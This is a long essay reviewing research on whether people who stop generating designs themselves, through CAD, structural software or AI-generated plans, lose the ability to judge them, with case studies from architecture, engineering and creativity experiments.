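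A welcoming attitude could help the architect recognise that an unfamiliar courtyard plan is the best of the set, but it is less obviously useful for checking the escape stair. Grant says performers were willing to give a strange act a chance, while managers looked for reasons to reject it. Someone checking a fire escape ought to look for reasons to reject it too. Berg's forecasters predicted what people would like, share and pay for, not whether the metal ring would hold the performer's weight.

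### Misjudging one's own rough ideas

People who generate ideas must also decide which ones to develop, usually before anyone else has seen them. In *When silver is gold*, Berg (2019) studied this decision in five experiments. According to Walsh (2019), participants typically came up with three solutions to a problem, such as how to keep people from falling asleep in self-driving cars. They ranked these by promise and developed one. Experts and consumers then rated the finished ideas for creativity.

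Participants' rankings of their ideas proved accurate when they spent little time on development, but when they spent longer, the idea they had ranked second tended to turn out best. Independent raters found the second-ranked ideas more abstract than the favourites. Berg's explanation is that people can see the merits of a concrete idea immediately, but have to develop an abstract one before they can see its merits. Participants were better at identifying their best idea if they asked themselves why it was good rather than how.

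So people who have just generated ideas can still misjudge them. Always picking the runner-up wouldn't solve this, because participants had only three or four ideas each. Berg told Walsh that with ten or twenty ideas, the most promising might be anywhere in the top half of a person's ranking below the favourite.

The architect's twenty AI-generated plans all look concrete because they include furniture and dimensions. Her own idea for a courtyard might still be vague, and she would need an afternoon to draw it. If people overvalue concreteness, she may drop the courtyard too early. This extrapolates from Berg's study of how people compare their own ideas with each other, not with finished AI designs.

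People are also too lenient with their own ideas. In *The Creative Endowment Effect*, a preprint, researchers had pairs of people review the same ideas and rewarded them for submitting only good ones. People submitted more of their own poor ideas than of their partner's. Telling them about the bias didn't eliminate it, but they became more selective when they returned to their ideas after several months.

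An architect choosing among AI-generated plans might escape this bias, because the plans aren't her own ideas. If she also designed other buildings, she would resemble the performers who judged their peers' acts, the most accurate group in the circus study. Berg's results therefore suggest a risk for architects who design nothing themselves, but they don't count against letting AI propose designs.

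Receiving an idea late may also make it harder to turn into a good product. Berg told Abrahams about a study in which Hollywood films were more creative on average when the director had also worked on the story or screenplay. Directors who can write may be more talented. But in a related experiment, people who received someone else's mature idea had no chance to develop a sense of ownership or a coherent vision for it. This evidence concerns the quality of the final product, not how well anyone judged it. An architect who has to turn a finished AI plan into a building could face the same difficulty even if she chose the right plan.

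### Are good generators good judges?

If generating ideas trains judgment, people who are good at coming up with ideas should tend to be good at evaluating them. In *Assessing Raters*, Ceh, Edelmann and colleagues (2021) asked 166 novices to rate answers to a standard creativity test, thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Raters with more creative potential were better at telling creative answers from uncreative ones, as were those with more creative achievements.

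More lenient raters, who were more inclined to appreciate creative answers, were also more discerning. People who spent longer on their ratings or were more motivated also did better. These findings don't show that generating ideas made anyone a better judge, since curiosity or intelligence could help people both generate and judge ideas.

People who have just made something don't necessarily judge similar work well. In *More than the eye of the beholder*, Birney, Beckmann and Seah gave 90 business students ten minutes to design a greeting card in a children's drawing program. Each student then rated their own card and one by another student. Another 30 students made no card but rated 45 cards each.

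| Average rating | Own card | Another student's card | Ratings by students who made no card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 48.1 | 45.6 | 38.9 |
| Appeal to buyers | 47.5 | 43.6 | 32.8 |

The card makers rated cards more generously than the other students did, even cards that weren't their own. They also hardly agreed with one another. The creativity rating a student gave their own card correlated at only 0.11 with the rating another card maker gave it. Ten minutes of generating ideas may have made them more receptive to ideas, as it may have done in Berg's laboratory. But they had also seen only two cards, and people may become harder to impress after seeing 45.

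Birney and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a rating came to the average rating from students who had not made a card. Students who gave more varied answers on a creativity test judged cards somewhat more accurately. Some students listed their own criteria before rating, much as the "managers" in Berg's experiment did, but this had no clear effect on how accurately they judged creativity. Writing criteria may therefore do little harm to people who have just made something, though these students were judging cards rather than forecasting which product would sell.

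Earlier studies disagreed about the link between creative ability and skill at evaluation. Birney and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Groborz and Necka that found no link, and a 1992 study by Runco and Smith in which people judged the originality of their own answers more accurately than that of other people's. Berg found the reverse among performers. Runco and Smith defined originality as how rare an answer was, and judging rarity is different from judging whether an audience will enjoy an act.

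Designers' own descriptions of their creativity are weaker evidence. In *Using Creativity Levels as a Criterion for Raters Selection in Creativity Assessment* (Yin, Hazeri and colleagues, 2022), 90 Chinese designers rated six ideas and filled in two questionnaires about themselves. Scores on the questionnaire about creative thinking were related to five of the eight sets of ratings, while scores on the one about expressing ideas were related to none. But Yin and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the ratings were, so designers who called themselves more creative may have rated the ideas differently but no more accurately.

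### Judging well without producing

The 30 students who made no greeting card agreed with one another fairly well, which shows that people can arrive at a shared standard by looking at many examples, without making one. This agreement can't prove that they were good judges, because it was also used to define the right answer. Birney and colleagues suggest that rating 45 cards gave these students experience that the card makers lacked. A reviewer who studies hundreds of clinics might gain similar experience.

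How closely untrained judges match experts seems to depend on what they are judging. Yin and colleagues summarise one study in which 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated 205 poems, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of only 0.21. In another, five experts and five non-experts rated 55 pieces of student work, and the correlation was 0.87. Neither study shows whether someone can become an expert judge without ever producing anything, because the experts may also have produced such work themselves.

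Academics who publish more don't always forecast better either. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had 208 academic experts predict the results of an experiment on 15 ways to motivate people to work at a task. Slate Star Codex's *Expert Prediction Of Experiments*, which appears to discuss the same study, reports that full professors did no better than doctoral students, nor did academics with many publications do better than those with few. But even the less prolific academics presumably did some research, so the study can't show what happens to people who stop. The experts' average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of individual forecasts. A panel of reviewers might therefore make up for some of its members' weaknesses, at least if they don't all make the same mistake.

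Judging ideas well doesn't necessarily help people design. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes a study in which students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability produced better revisions, but how accurately students judged the AI's ideas made no difference to the quality of their revisions.

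The same paper describes an analysis of Artbreeder, a website where people make new images by remixing existing ones. Across 130,882 chains of remixes, users tended to start from simple, familiar images, although remixes of unusual ones became more popular. These users were creating images themselves, but they still tended to pass over novel ones, much as the circus managers did. Picking an image to remix may not involve enough divergent thinking to give people the advantage Berg's performers had.

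## What did computer-aided design change in how designers think?

Architects and engineers have already handed drawing, one part of generating designs, over to computers. Before computer-aided design (CAD), they drew by hand on a board, revised plans on tracing paper laid over them, and built cardboard models. With CAD they draw on a screen, and in 3D CAD they build a digital model they can rotate, measure and print from any side. Lawson (2002) wrote in *CAD and creativity* that practically useful CAD had existed for about 25 years, which puts its arrival in the late 1970s. It spread over the next two decades.

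If judging a design well depended on drawing by hand, the spread of CAD should have made designers noticeably worse at it. Researchers did look for changes in how designers think, but they mostly asked whether CAD made designers less creative, and seldom whether it made them worse judges of designs.

### What designers feared losing

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began putting computers into its undergraduate courses in 1983, and its architecture school received AutoCAD, a drafting program, the following year. Turkle and Schön (1988), in *Project Athena at MIT*, report what teachers and students thought of the change. (Schön also described Petra's school plan.) Their team interviewed 11 teachers of architecture and planning, all of whom used computers in their work, and 14 students.

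The researchers found a "sacred space" in every department they studied, a part of the work that teachers wanted to keep computers out of. Many architects wanted to protect the artistry of design, especially drawing. The fear most clearly about judgment came from some civil engineers, who wanted to keep software away from structural analysis because it might blind engineers to errors.

The architects and planners had mixed feelings about designing on a computer. They could try more solutions and revise drawings in less time, and students who drew badly could now take part. But students easily got lost among the options, people felt less attached to the results, and the drawings had less artistic value. These are all impressions, mostly of what it was like to produce designs.

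Some of what Turkle and Schön heard suggests that a computer could even help train judgment. Civil engineering students used a program called GROWLTIGER to make many small changes to a frame or truss and see at once how it bent. Some were surprised to learn that removing a piece could make a structure stiffer. The program sped up Schön's cycle of looking, changing and looking again.

Turkle returned to the subject two decades later in *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), where she describes architecture students who no longer design with a pencil. In the opening chapter, *What Does Simulation Want?*, she reports a common anxiety that senior colleagues who knew how to revise drawings by hand might, when they retired, take with them something that software could not teach.

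Howard Ramsen, one of the architects Turkle interviewed, trained in the 1970s. He said he checked every dimension when he drew a building himself, but felt it would be presumptuous to check a computer that worked to hundredths of an inch. On one large project, he entered something wrong and didn't check the drawings that came back. The contractor, who used to check hand-drawn plans all the time, didn't check them either and poured the foundation with the mistake in it.

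Ramsen's story is about judgment, and it sounds like overreliance rather than skill decay. He had learned to check drawings through years of drawing by hand, and he still checked the ones he made himself, but he didn't check printouts. This is one man's recollection, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

Some senior architects never learned the software and worked through a younger colleague who had. In one firm Turkle describes, the principal designer sketched a building, an apprentice turned the sketch into a digital model, and the principal revised it on tracing paper laid over a printout. Later he stopped asking for printouts and made his changes at the screen, with the apprentice beside him. This is closer than most uses of CAD to having someone else generate the ideas, although the ideas were still the principal's.

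Donna Gordon, an architect who had done the computer work for several such principals, thought that people in her position were better able to see when "something is wrong or something could be better". She felt she knew the building from the inside, while the principal was looking over her shoulder. If she was right, making a model helps a person find its faults more than watching someone else make it does. But she was describing her own strengths, and nobody tested the claim by planting faults in a model to see whether the person who made it or the principal found more of them.

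### Inside a rocket engine team

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, studied CAD from inside a team of six engineers developing an experimental rocket engine. One of the researchers worked on the project part-time for 12 months, doing a lot of CAD work, and later full-time for 8 months. Three of the engineers used an advanced 3D program, and the other three spent much less of their time using a simpler 2D one.

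The researcher noted incidents in which CAD seemed to help or hinder creative work, and discussed them with the team. He did not try to measure anyone's creativity, partly because that would have disrupted the project at a crucial time. The result is an observer's account of how a team produced designs, with a few remarks about how it judged them. Robertson and Radcliffe used these incidents to propose four mechanisms by which CAD may affect creative problem solving.

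The helpful effect, called enhanced visualisation and communication, was that the engineers could see their ideas more clearly and explain them to each other more easily. But a group crowded around one monitor could not easily brainstorm or evaluate ideas.

In circumscribed thinking, the tool's abilities shape the design. Under time pressure, the engineers sometimes chose what was easiest to model over what best met the requirements. As the 3D users became more proficient, they also made more complicated parts, and the team's aim shifted from a simple, sufficient design to a perfect one. In Lawson's example of a poor match between tool and thought, architects imagine a roof as ridges, valleys and eaves, but much modelling software made them assemble it from wedges, pyramids and blocks.

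Bounded ideation means having fewer ideas because long hours of CAD work are tedious and frustrating. The three engineers who did not use the advanced 3D program came up with more ideas than the three who did, and the best sessions took place away from computers, in small meetings with a lot of sketching and talking. With so few people, the difference could easily have come from their personalities or assigned jobs.

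Premature fixation means becoming unwilling to change a design because the model of it is already detailed. In many 3D programs, designers can link dimensions so that changing one part updates others. This makes small changes easy, but a new concept may require rebuilding all the links. The team resisted ideas that would have required rebuilding, even ones that would have solved many problems or made the project less risky.

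Of the four, premature fixation has the most to do with judgment, because the engineers had to decide whether a change was worth making. They weren't necessarily wrong each time they refused. Rebuilding a model takes time, and a team with a deadline may do better to finish a decent design than to start a better one. Robertson and Radcliffe evidently thought the team resisted changes more than the time needed for rebuilding could explain, but they didn't compare the designs the team kept with the ones it rejected.

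### What 212 CAD users said

Robertson and Radcliffe surveyed engineering designers to find out whether the four mechanisms existed outside one unusual team. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and online CAD forums, and received 255 responses from 31 countries, of which 212 were complete enough to use. Of the respondents, 88% had at least four years of experience, and people who visit CAD forums probably like CAD more than most designers do.

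On circumscribed thinking, just over half of respondents chose the answer that they loved their tool's power and often went beyond the requirements in pursuit of perfection. About a quarter said that the requirements alone determined their designs. The remaining 19% said that the tool's limits, or their own limits in using it, could affect the design, and most of them chose the mildest of the answers that said so.

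The survey question on bounded ideation was about motivation. Answers ranged from loving CAD to finding it so mind-numbing that "a trained monkey could do my job". The researchers judged that 17% of respondents may have had spells of low motivation. Bored engineers may well have fewer ideas, but the survey didn't count ideas.

For premature fixation, respondents imagined that they had spent weeks building a detailed model of a hatch that had to close automatically to keep high-pressure gas in a chamber. The design used an electric motor, and a colleague suggested a pneumatic cylinder instead. Only 5% said they would argue against the change. An unusually large number wrote in their own answer, and some of them said it would depend on the schedule.

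The 5% may understate the problem, because respondents did not have to judge the designs themselves. The question described the pneumatic design as simpler, with fewer ways to fail, and the answer in favour of switching called it "obviously a better idea". Respondents only had to decide whether they would be willing to redo their work. In a real meeting, an engineer who has spent weeks on a motor must first recognise that somebody else's rough suggestion is better, and attachment to the old design could do the most harm at that step.

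Respondents also seemed to know how to avoid premature fixation. Only 13% said they would start with a highly structured model of the motor, while 45% would begin with a basic one and add the structure later. Robertson and Radcliffe list premature fixation in their conclusion among the effects that are "quite widespread". But in their results section they describe it as real but not widespread, which fits the figures better.

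They had expected people who used CAD constantly to show more bounded ideation than those who didn't.

| Answer | Constant users (124) | Other users (87) |
|---|---|---|
| Often aims for perfection, beyond the requirements | 59% | 41% |
| Requirements alone determine the design | 21% | 31% |
| No sign of bounded ideation | 36% | 26% |
| Moderate bounded ideation | 8% | 20% |
| Would build a highly structured model immediately | 16% | 9% |
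| Would argue against the better hatch | 7% | 1% |

Constant CAD users showed less of this effect. Robertson and Radcliffe point out that constant use might protect people's enthusiasm, or that people who already enjoy CAD might take the jobs that involve most of it. The cause is just as uncertain for fixation, where constant users looked worse, and those percentages represent only about nine people against one.

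One respondent feared that modelling ideas too early had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker". This is the closest the survey comes to a report of skill decay, but it describes one person's feeling about generating ideas rather than judging them.

### Drawings that look finished too soon

During the rocket project, Robertson and Radcliffe noticed that a detailed CAD model could convey "an illusion of completeness" to a group and discourage creative thought. They give this only one sentence, but it may be the paper's most important observation for reviewers, because people who think a design is finished have less reason to ask what is wrong with it or what else the designer might have tried.

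Detail used to be a fairly reliable sign of how far a design had progressed, because nobody spent days inking every window frame until the main decisions were settled. Marshall Tomlin, a young designer who produced computer renderings at an architecture firm, told Turkle that he was adding details to what looked like final drawings while the firm's engineers were still working out the basic geometry. Ramsen had noticed that at his old firm, a building "seemed finished" once the designers had entered more or less their first idea, so they stopped changing it too early.

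Lawson, an architect and psychologist who had helped develop CAD software, examined students at half a dozen universities in three countries and found some with dazzling computer presentations of poor designs. He argues that this was rare before CAD because drawing and designing well require similar visual sensitivity, so a student who could do one could usually do the other. An examiner who judged a design by its drawing would therefore seldom have been far wrong. With CAD, a student could produce an impressive image of a curved shell without asking whether the building needed one.

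Lawson thought that these students were bypassing the critical eye that design schools try to teach. He also reports that he and other critics had seen national prizes go to work that would have stood no chance before CAD. If he is right, experienced juries were misjudging designs, even though most of their members had presumably learned to draw by hand. But the evidence for this is only his disagreement with the juries. He says he relies largely on anecdote, and an examiner is likely to remember a bad design with a beautiful rendering.

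In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues tested the effect of finish more directly. They gave a questionnaire to about 150 German architects and architecture students, and 54 returned it. The questionnaire showed three pictures of the same building: a precise line drawing from a CAD program, a shaded image, and what looked like a pencil sketch. A computer had produced all three from one digital model, so only the style differed.

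Among the respondents who regularly used CAD, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8% would use it for a final presentation. They rated the sketch as the most likely to stimulate discussion and changes, and the shaded image as the least likely. When Schumann and colleagues asked how they would propose a change, 69% said they would draw directly on the sketch, and 33% said they would draw on the shaded image.

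This is good evidence that a polished picture makes architects less inclined to alter a design, though it relies on what people said they would do. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because nobody had to find a fault or choose the better of two buildings. The respondents also found the precise line drawing clearer and easier to understand than the sketch. A sketchy plan of the clinic might encourage the architect to move the waiting area, while a precise one might make it easier to see that a door blocks the escape stair.

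School pupils seem to treat finished images with similar respect. *Putting the Design into Computer Aided Design* (Chester, 2010) cites a survey by Hodgson and Fraser in which only 29% of pupils were willing to sketch over a printout of their CAD work. Hodgson and Fraser thought the pupils were preserving "precious" images. But 42% of pupils said they had completed the design before they modelled it, so some may have had nothing left to change.

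Since the style of the picture made such a difference even when the building was the same, an office could try showing early AI-generated plans as rough sketches. Schumann and colleagues' study can't show whether reviewers would then catch more of the bad plans.

### Sketching against modelling

In *A Study on the Role of Computer-aided Design in Design Creativity*, Sreekanth and Viswanathan (2019) had 63 students in a first-year engineering course use CAD to design an innovative table during one lab session. One class first saw a hand-drawn picture of an ornate table, another saw a drawing of a plain table with two drawers, and a third saw no example. The students knew that their grade would depend on creativity, and those who saw an example were told not to reuse its features. Because all the students used CAD, the experiment cannot show whether CAD itself causes fixation. Testing that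 would require comparing designers who use CAD with designers who use a pencil, given the same task and the same amount of time.

The students who saw the ornate table copied more features from their example than the other students did. Their designs had about as many new features as everyone else's, so the copied features were in addition to their own ideas. Sreekanth and Viswanathan calculated that new features made up a smaller share of these students' designs. They call this difference statistically significant, but they report a p-value of 0.14, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

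Sreekanth and Viswanathan found that a detailed example, in this case a hand drawing, leads people to copy details. They take the copying as support for the claim that designers fixate when they use CAD. But all the students used CAD, so the experiment can't show that they would have copied less with a pencil. The researchers acknowledge this and say they were planning a study to compare the two.

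Other comparisons of CAD with sketching are mixed. Sreekanth and Viswanathan cite Veisz and colleagues (2012) for the concern that the time it takes to build a CAD model can harm early ideas. They also describe a 2015 study by Atilola and Linsey in which designers were better at identifying the key features of an example when they saw it in CAD form than as a hand sketch. That task is close to evaluating someone else's design. *Prominence of Conceptual Design with Computer-Aided Design Tools* (Nourimand and Olechowski, 2020) cites work by Buchal suggesting that CAD can be as effective as sketching in early design.

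Sketching may help people break shapes apart and discover new ones among the pieces. According to Chester, experiments by Verstijnen and colleagues found that people needed a sketch to do this, but could combine shapes in their heads. That could help explain why the blindfolded architects managed so well, if much of their work was fitting known rooms together. The experiments don't show that sketching on paper is better than drawing on a screen.

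CAD can also allow people to generate designs when they otherwise could not. Lawson describes an experiment by Robert Aish in which nursery school teachers designed a nursery with a very simple CAD system. A panel of other nursery teachers rated these designs above those by architects. The panel may have shared the tastes of the teachers who made the designs, but those teachers also knew what working in a nursery was like, which an architect has to learn from someone else.

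### Keeping the pencil nearby

Many designers used CAD selectively. In the survey by Robertson and Radcliffe, people sketched, talked and used drawing boards more when a design was immature than when it was fully developed. One respondent's advice for the start of a project was "STEP AWAY FROM THE MOUSE!" Yet CAD was still the most common way of working even on immature designs. It may have been the best tool available, or people may have used it out of habit.

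The architects Turkle met in the 2000s kept clay, cardboard and wooden dowels on their desks, next to very large screens. Some waited until a design had settled before putting it into the computer, although the software was supposed to help them play with unsettled ideas. They also checked their digital models against cardboard ones, which they found more real. Such checks might be necessary because, as one young architect said at a 2005 workshop, a digital design could be so novel that "you can't judge it anymore", because he had nothing outside the model to compare it with.

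These habits may depend on having learned to sketch. Nourimand and Olechowski surveyed 28 design professionals, mostly mechanical engineers in North America, and concluded that recent graduates were more comfortable with digital tools and more likely to use CAD for early concepts. About 370 people saw the invitation, so the 28 who replied may not be typical. If the pattern is real, starting on paper could disappear as older designers retire.

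Teachers can bring sketching back into CAD courses. Chester lent drawing tablets to 10 first-year students on a CAD course and had them sketch while designing a toilet roll holder. The students tended to agree that sketching away from the CAD program had improved their final design. They were also happy to draw over their CAD images, perhaps because this didn't spoil a printout. The study had no comparison group, and nobody rated the designs.

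### How far CAD resembles generative AI

If Petra had designed her school in CAD, the program would have replaced her pencil, but she would still have thought of each change, made it and judged the result. An architect who picks among twenty AI-generated clinic plans does only the judging.

For this reason, the fact that good architecture survived CAD offers little reassurance about AI. However, a few CAD practices did partly shift designers from generating designs towards selecting them. Tomlin spent much of his time choosing from menus and was always tempted to accept the default, and Ramsen once worked for a firm that gave its architects a set of "starter elements" to develop. Both told Turkle that their work felt less like their own, but neither said whether he had become a worse judge of it.

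Not all the fears about CAD apply to AI either. The rocket engineers resisted new ideas partly because rebuilding a detailed model would take so much work. When a program can produce another plan in minutes, the architect loses little by rejecting one, so this cause of fixation should weaken. It could return once she has spent two weeks correcting the plan she chose.

The illusion of completeness, however, is likely to get stronger with AI. Tomlin's renderings came from a team that was still working on the geometry and knew it hadn't finished. An AI-generated plan can arrive with every door and chair in place before anyone has thought about any of them. A reviewer who takes detail as a sign of care would then be wrong about the whole drawing, rather than part of it as Tomlin's clients would have been.

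None of these studies tested whether designers who had learned by hand found more of the known faults in a set of plans than designers who had learned on a screen. Researchers could have run this test in the 1990s, when many offices employed both. It would be hard to run now because so few working designers have never used CAD. A similar test is still possible for AI because some practices have not adopted it yet.

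## Can engineers who no longer calculate by hand still catch wrong results?

Structural engineers calculate the forces in a building's beams and columns and choose members strong enough to carry them. In the 1950s they did nearly all of this by hand. Software now does most of the arithmetic, but engineers are still responsible for the result. Many possible mistakes can be checked against a definite right answer, so if people lose the ability to catch errors in work they no longer do themselves, the loss should be easier to see here than in architecture after the arrival of CAD.

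The software also changed the skills engineers need. May and Johnson (2008), in *The Teaching of Structural Analysis*, explain that engineers once had to simplify a complicated structure until they could solve it by hand, and a bad choice of method could leave them with too many equations. Programs can now analyse almost any structure an engineer is likely to meet, so the difficult parts are choosing a suitable model, deciding how detailed it should be, and checking the results. May and Johnson warn that the software can give engineers a false sense of security and lead them to check too little.

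Engineers who use analysis software hand over less than architects who delegate ideation to AI. They usually still decide where the columns go, but the software does the calculations. Engineers had used those calculations both to generate designs (how big should this beam be?) and to judge them (is this beam big enough?).

### Checking one beam

A reasonableness check tests a computed result against physical principles, rough estimates or expected behaviour. Suppose a steel beam spans 10 metres over the clinic's waiting area and carries 12 kilonewtons on every metre of its length, roughly the weight of a small car. The beam is "simply supported", meaning that its ends rest on supports that let them tilt freely. The engineer needs to know the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam at a given point. In this beam it is greatest in the middle, where it equals

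M = wL²/8

where w is the load per metre and L is the span. This gives 12 × 10² ÷ 8 = 150 kilonewton-metres.

The formula comes from balancing forces. The whole load is 120 kilonewtons, so each support pushes up with 60. On the left half of the beam, the support is 5 metres from the middle, so it produces a turning effect there of 60 × 5 = 300 kilonewton-metres. The load on that half is also 60 kilonewtons, and its centre is 2.5 metres from the middle, so it turns the half-beam the other way by 60 × 2.5 = 150. The middle of the beam has to resist the difference, which is 150 kilonewton-metres.

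Suppose the program gives 50 instead. Whoever built the model probably fixed the ends so that they can't tilt. The moment in such a beam is wL²/24, or 50 kilonewton-metres, in the middle and 100 at each end. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the real beam's ends can tilt. If the engineer designed for 50, the middle of the real beam would have to resist three times that moment.

Different checks catch different mistakes. Adding up the forces at the supports would reveal a slipped decimal point, since entering a load as 1.2 instead of 12 would reduce the total from 120 kilonewtons to 12 kilonewtons. It would not reveal the rigid ends, because they don't change the total. *Quick Methods* (Hanson, 2006) gives a rule of thumb that a steel beam's depth should be about one twenty-fourth of its span, which is 42 centimetres here. If the program proposes a beam 20 centimetres deep, the engineer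 should recheck the result.

An engineer could also find the mistake from the beam's shape, without any numbers. A simply supported beam sags along its whole length, while a beam with rigid ends sags in the middle and curves the opposite way near the supports. An engineer who expects the first shape but sees the second on the screen has reason to check the end supports in the model.

Repeating a calculation by hand doesn't help if the assumption behind it is wrong. May and Johnson describe Hambly's paradox, a puzzle about two stools. A weight W on a three-legged stool puts W/3 on each leg. On a four-legged stool, a standard analysis gives W/4 per leg. But if the floor is slightly uneven and one leg doesn't touch it, the diagonally opposite leg carries nothing either, and the other two carry W/2 each, twice the calculated force. An engineer who assumed perfect contact would also get W/4 by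 hand, and would have to remember that floors are uneven to catch the error.

### Estimating before calculating

Robert Silman, who trained as a structural engineer in the 1950s, credits the slide rule with teaching him to spot errors. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so he had to estimate the answer first. In *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, Silman (2018) recalls that after he and his colleagues had filled pages with calculations for irregular concrete floors, they could guess the reinforcement fairly accurately before calculating it. When he reviews drawings, young engineers ask how he found a mistake so quickly.

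Silman's firm was an early developer of structural software, and he admits that the old methods could not model a whole building in three dimensions. Still, his account is one engineer's impression of his own judgment, and he would not know about errors he missed. In his explanation, estimating also matters more than arithmetic. The slide rule forced engineers to estimate, but software users could choose to do the same by writing down an expected answer before running the program.

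The historian of technology Eugene Ferguson argued that engineers' intuitive understanding had weakened because their training had changed. His article *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in Invention & Technology, describes how American students used to draw machines repeatedly, work in foundries and visit power plants, which gave them a feel for how materials behave. By the 1980s, engineering schools had replaced much of this with theory and computer analysis. Ferguson also argued that nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgment rather than faulty calculation.

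One of Ferguson's examples is a refrigerator compressor that General Electric introduced in 1986. The designers had little experience with that type of compressor and rejected advice to work with a firm that did. A technician with thirty years in the testing laboratory noticed discoloured parts and worn-looking bearings, but managers disregarded the warning. The company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million. This was a failure of judgment, as Ferguson says, but the technician had judged the compressor correctly.

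Ferguson's other examples make it hard to blame computers or modern teaching for design failures. He discusses the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 74 workers, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940. The designers of both had the traditional training he admired. He also collected newspaper cuttings about failures without counting successes, so we can't tell from them whether bad judgment became more common after engineers stopped calculating by hand.

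### Sketching without numbers

A test by the British engineer David Brohn comes closer to measuring the feel Ferguson described. People taking it sketch the bending moments in simple structures of beams and columns without calculating them. For the clinic's beam, a correct sketch would be a single curve, zero at both ends and greatest in the middle. For a frame with several connected members, people have to picture how it would deform and work out which side of each member would stretch.

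This test measures whether engineers can draw diagrams, and someone who can't draw the right diagram could perhaps still recognise a wrong one. But the two tasks are closely related, because an engineer who can sketch roughly what the program should show can compare its output with the sketch. Brohn's training course, which he describes in *Understanding structural behaviour*, teaches engineers to draw the bent shape, the support forces and the moments, and to check each against the other two.

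Brohn and Cowan (1977) gave two tests of this kind to several groups of civil engineering students and concluded that the average student understood structures less well than teachers should expect. Brohn later described a 20-item test that he used in a 15-year study, with graduates joining the engineering firm Arup as the control group. According to May and Johnson, he gave graduates an identical test for more than 30 years. The results were always poor, averaging around 25%, and by 2008 they had recently worsened. In *Structural behaviour revisited* (2021), Brohn still lamented how little graduates understood and called on universities to address this.

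A score of 25% from people about to design buildings is alarming, but it doesn't show that they had lost a skill, because Brohn tested them at the start of their careers. At most, it shows that they had never developed it. Their future managers may have scored just as badly at the same age and learned at work. Brohn could have checked whether engineers learn the skill at work by testing the same people again after ten years of practice.

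### How much did engineers use computers in 1977?

The first poor results came when engineers had begun using computers in practice, but their use was far from universal. In July 1966, R. K. Livesley opened an international conference on structural computing in Newcastle with a review of twenty years of progress. The Arup Journal devoted most of its January 1968 issue to the firm's computer, including articles on road design and a program for retaining walls. In March 1978, it described GLADYS, a computer system for reinforced concrete calculations.

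In 1970, Silman's firm asked New York City's building department how to submit calculations from its new program for steel beams. The department told the firm to do prototype calculations by hand and submit the computer's results alongside them. The firm's rented computer took punched cards and was slow, running for many minutes on fairly simple problems.

Universities changed later than the leading firms. May and Johnson, who began their academic careers in the 1970s, recall that courses and examinations used to centre on choosing a suitable method for analysing a structure by hand. As late as 1989, the opinion article *Why Not Teach Computer Analysis?* reported that teachers agreed that computers should change their courses but did not agree on how. The students Brohn and Cowan tested had therefore most likely learned to analyse structures mainly by hand.

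So software probably didn't cause the low scores of 1977, and hand calculation evidently didn't guarantee an understanding of structures. A person can follow a procedure through several pages of arithmetic and get the right number without picturing the beam bending. Silman may have learned more from his estimates than from the calculations that followed, and students with a set method and a neat exam problem may not have needed to estimate.

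Software may have contributed to the later decline, but May and Johnson list several other changes over the same period. More young people went to university, and many arrived with weaker mathematics and mechanics. Courses added management, safety and environmental subjects, which left less time for structures. Any of these changes could lower scores even if every student still calculated by hand.

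May and Johnson also asked what kind of hand calculation was worth keeping. They received 25 responses from academics and 25 from industry, each rating topics from 0 to 5.

| Importance | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand analysis, for understanding | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Simple hand analysis, for practice | 4.88 | 4.86 |
| Complex hand analysis, for understanding | 4.04 | 3.90 |
| Complex hand analysis, for practice | 3.13 | 3.22 |

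"Simple" structures here are ones like the clinic's beam, where balancing the forces is enough to find the answer. In complex ones, like the four-legged stool, the answer also depends on how the parts deform. These are opinions, not measured findings, about what helps people understand structures. But if they are right, engineers could give up the long calculations without much harm as long as they kept doing the short ones.

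Rules of thumb also survived from the old practice, but their purpose changed from generating designs to judging them. Before computers, engineers used them to size members they couldn't analyse exactly. *Structural Engineering Heuristics in an Engineering Workplace and Academic Environments* (Barner, Brown and Linton, 2020) explains that more precise analysis later proved some of these rules wrong, while others became quick checks on software.

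### How engineers say they find errors

James Hanson, who teaches civil engineering, interviewed 35 structural engineers from nine firms about times they had found something unreasonable in an analysis or design. Their experience ranged from less than a year to 55 years, with a median of eight. They described 67 specific cases and 20 common problems.

Hanson sorts the causes of error into four groups. Engineers simplify the real structure, for instance by treating a slightly bent column as perfectly straight. Design formulas also contain assumptions. Computers round off numbers. People make mistakes, such as entering the wrong load or forgetting to change a setting. The safety margins in building codes cover most errors of the first three kinds but not human mistakes, and every error the engineers described to Hanson was a human mistake.

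| How engineers found the error | Cases (of 87) | What it seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two approaches or situations | 23 | A hand calculation, a second program or a second set of conditions |
| Previous experience | 22 | Memory of similar projects |
| In the field | 14 | Someone who notices during or after construction |
| Other | 14 | Often a routine, such as checking which building code applies |
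| Rules of thumb | 7 | A simple formula and a sense of when it applies |
| Visualisation | 5 | The ability to trace forces down to the foundation |
| Could not remember | 2 | |

Hanson counted the cases, and the right-hand column is an inference from his descriptions. Few of the methods require an engineer to have spent years calculating by hand. The most common method, comparison, sometimes involves a hand calculation, but it can be as short as the one for the clinic's beam. An engineer can also compare the results of two programs, though this may not reveal the error if the same person enters the same wrong load in both.

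Previous experience is harder to replace. Hanson says it usually involves recognising that a situation resembles an earlier project, and that it can't be taught. But an engineer could remember how heavy the beams were in the last three clinics without having calculated any of them by hand. The generation effect suggests they might remember less from reviewing a project than from designing it, but Hanson's interviews don't show whether they do.

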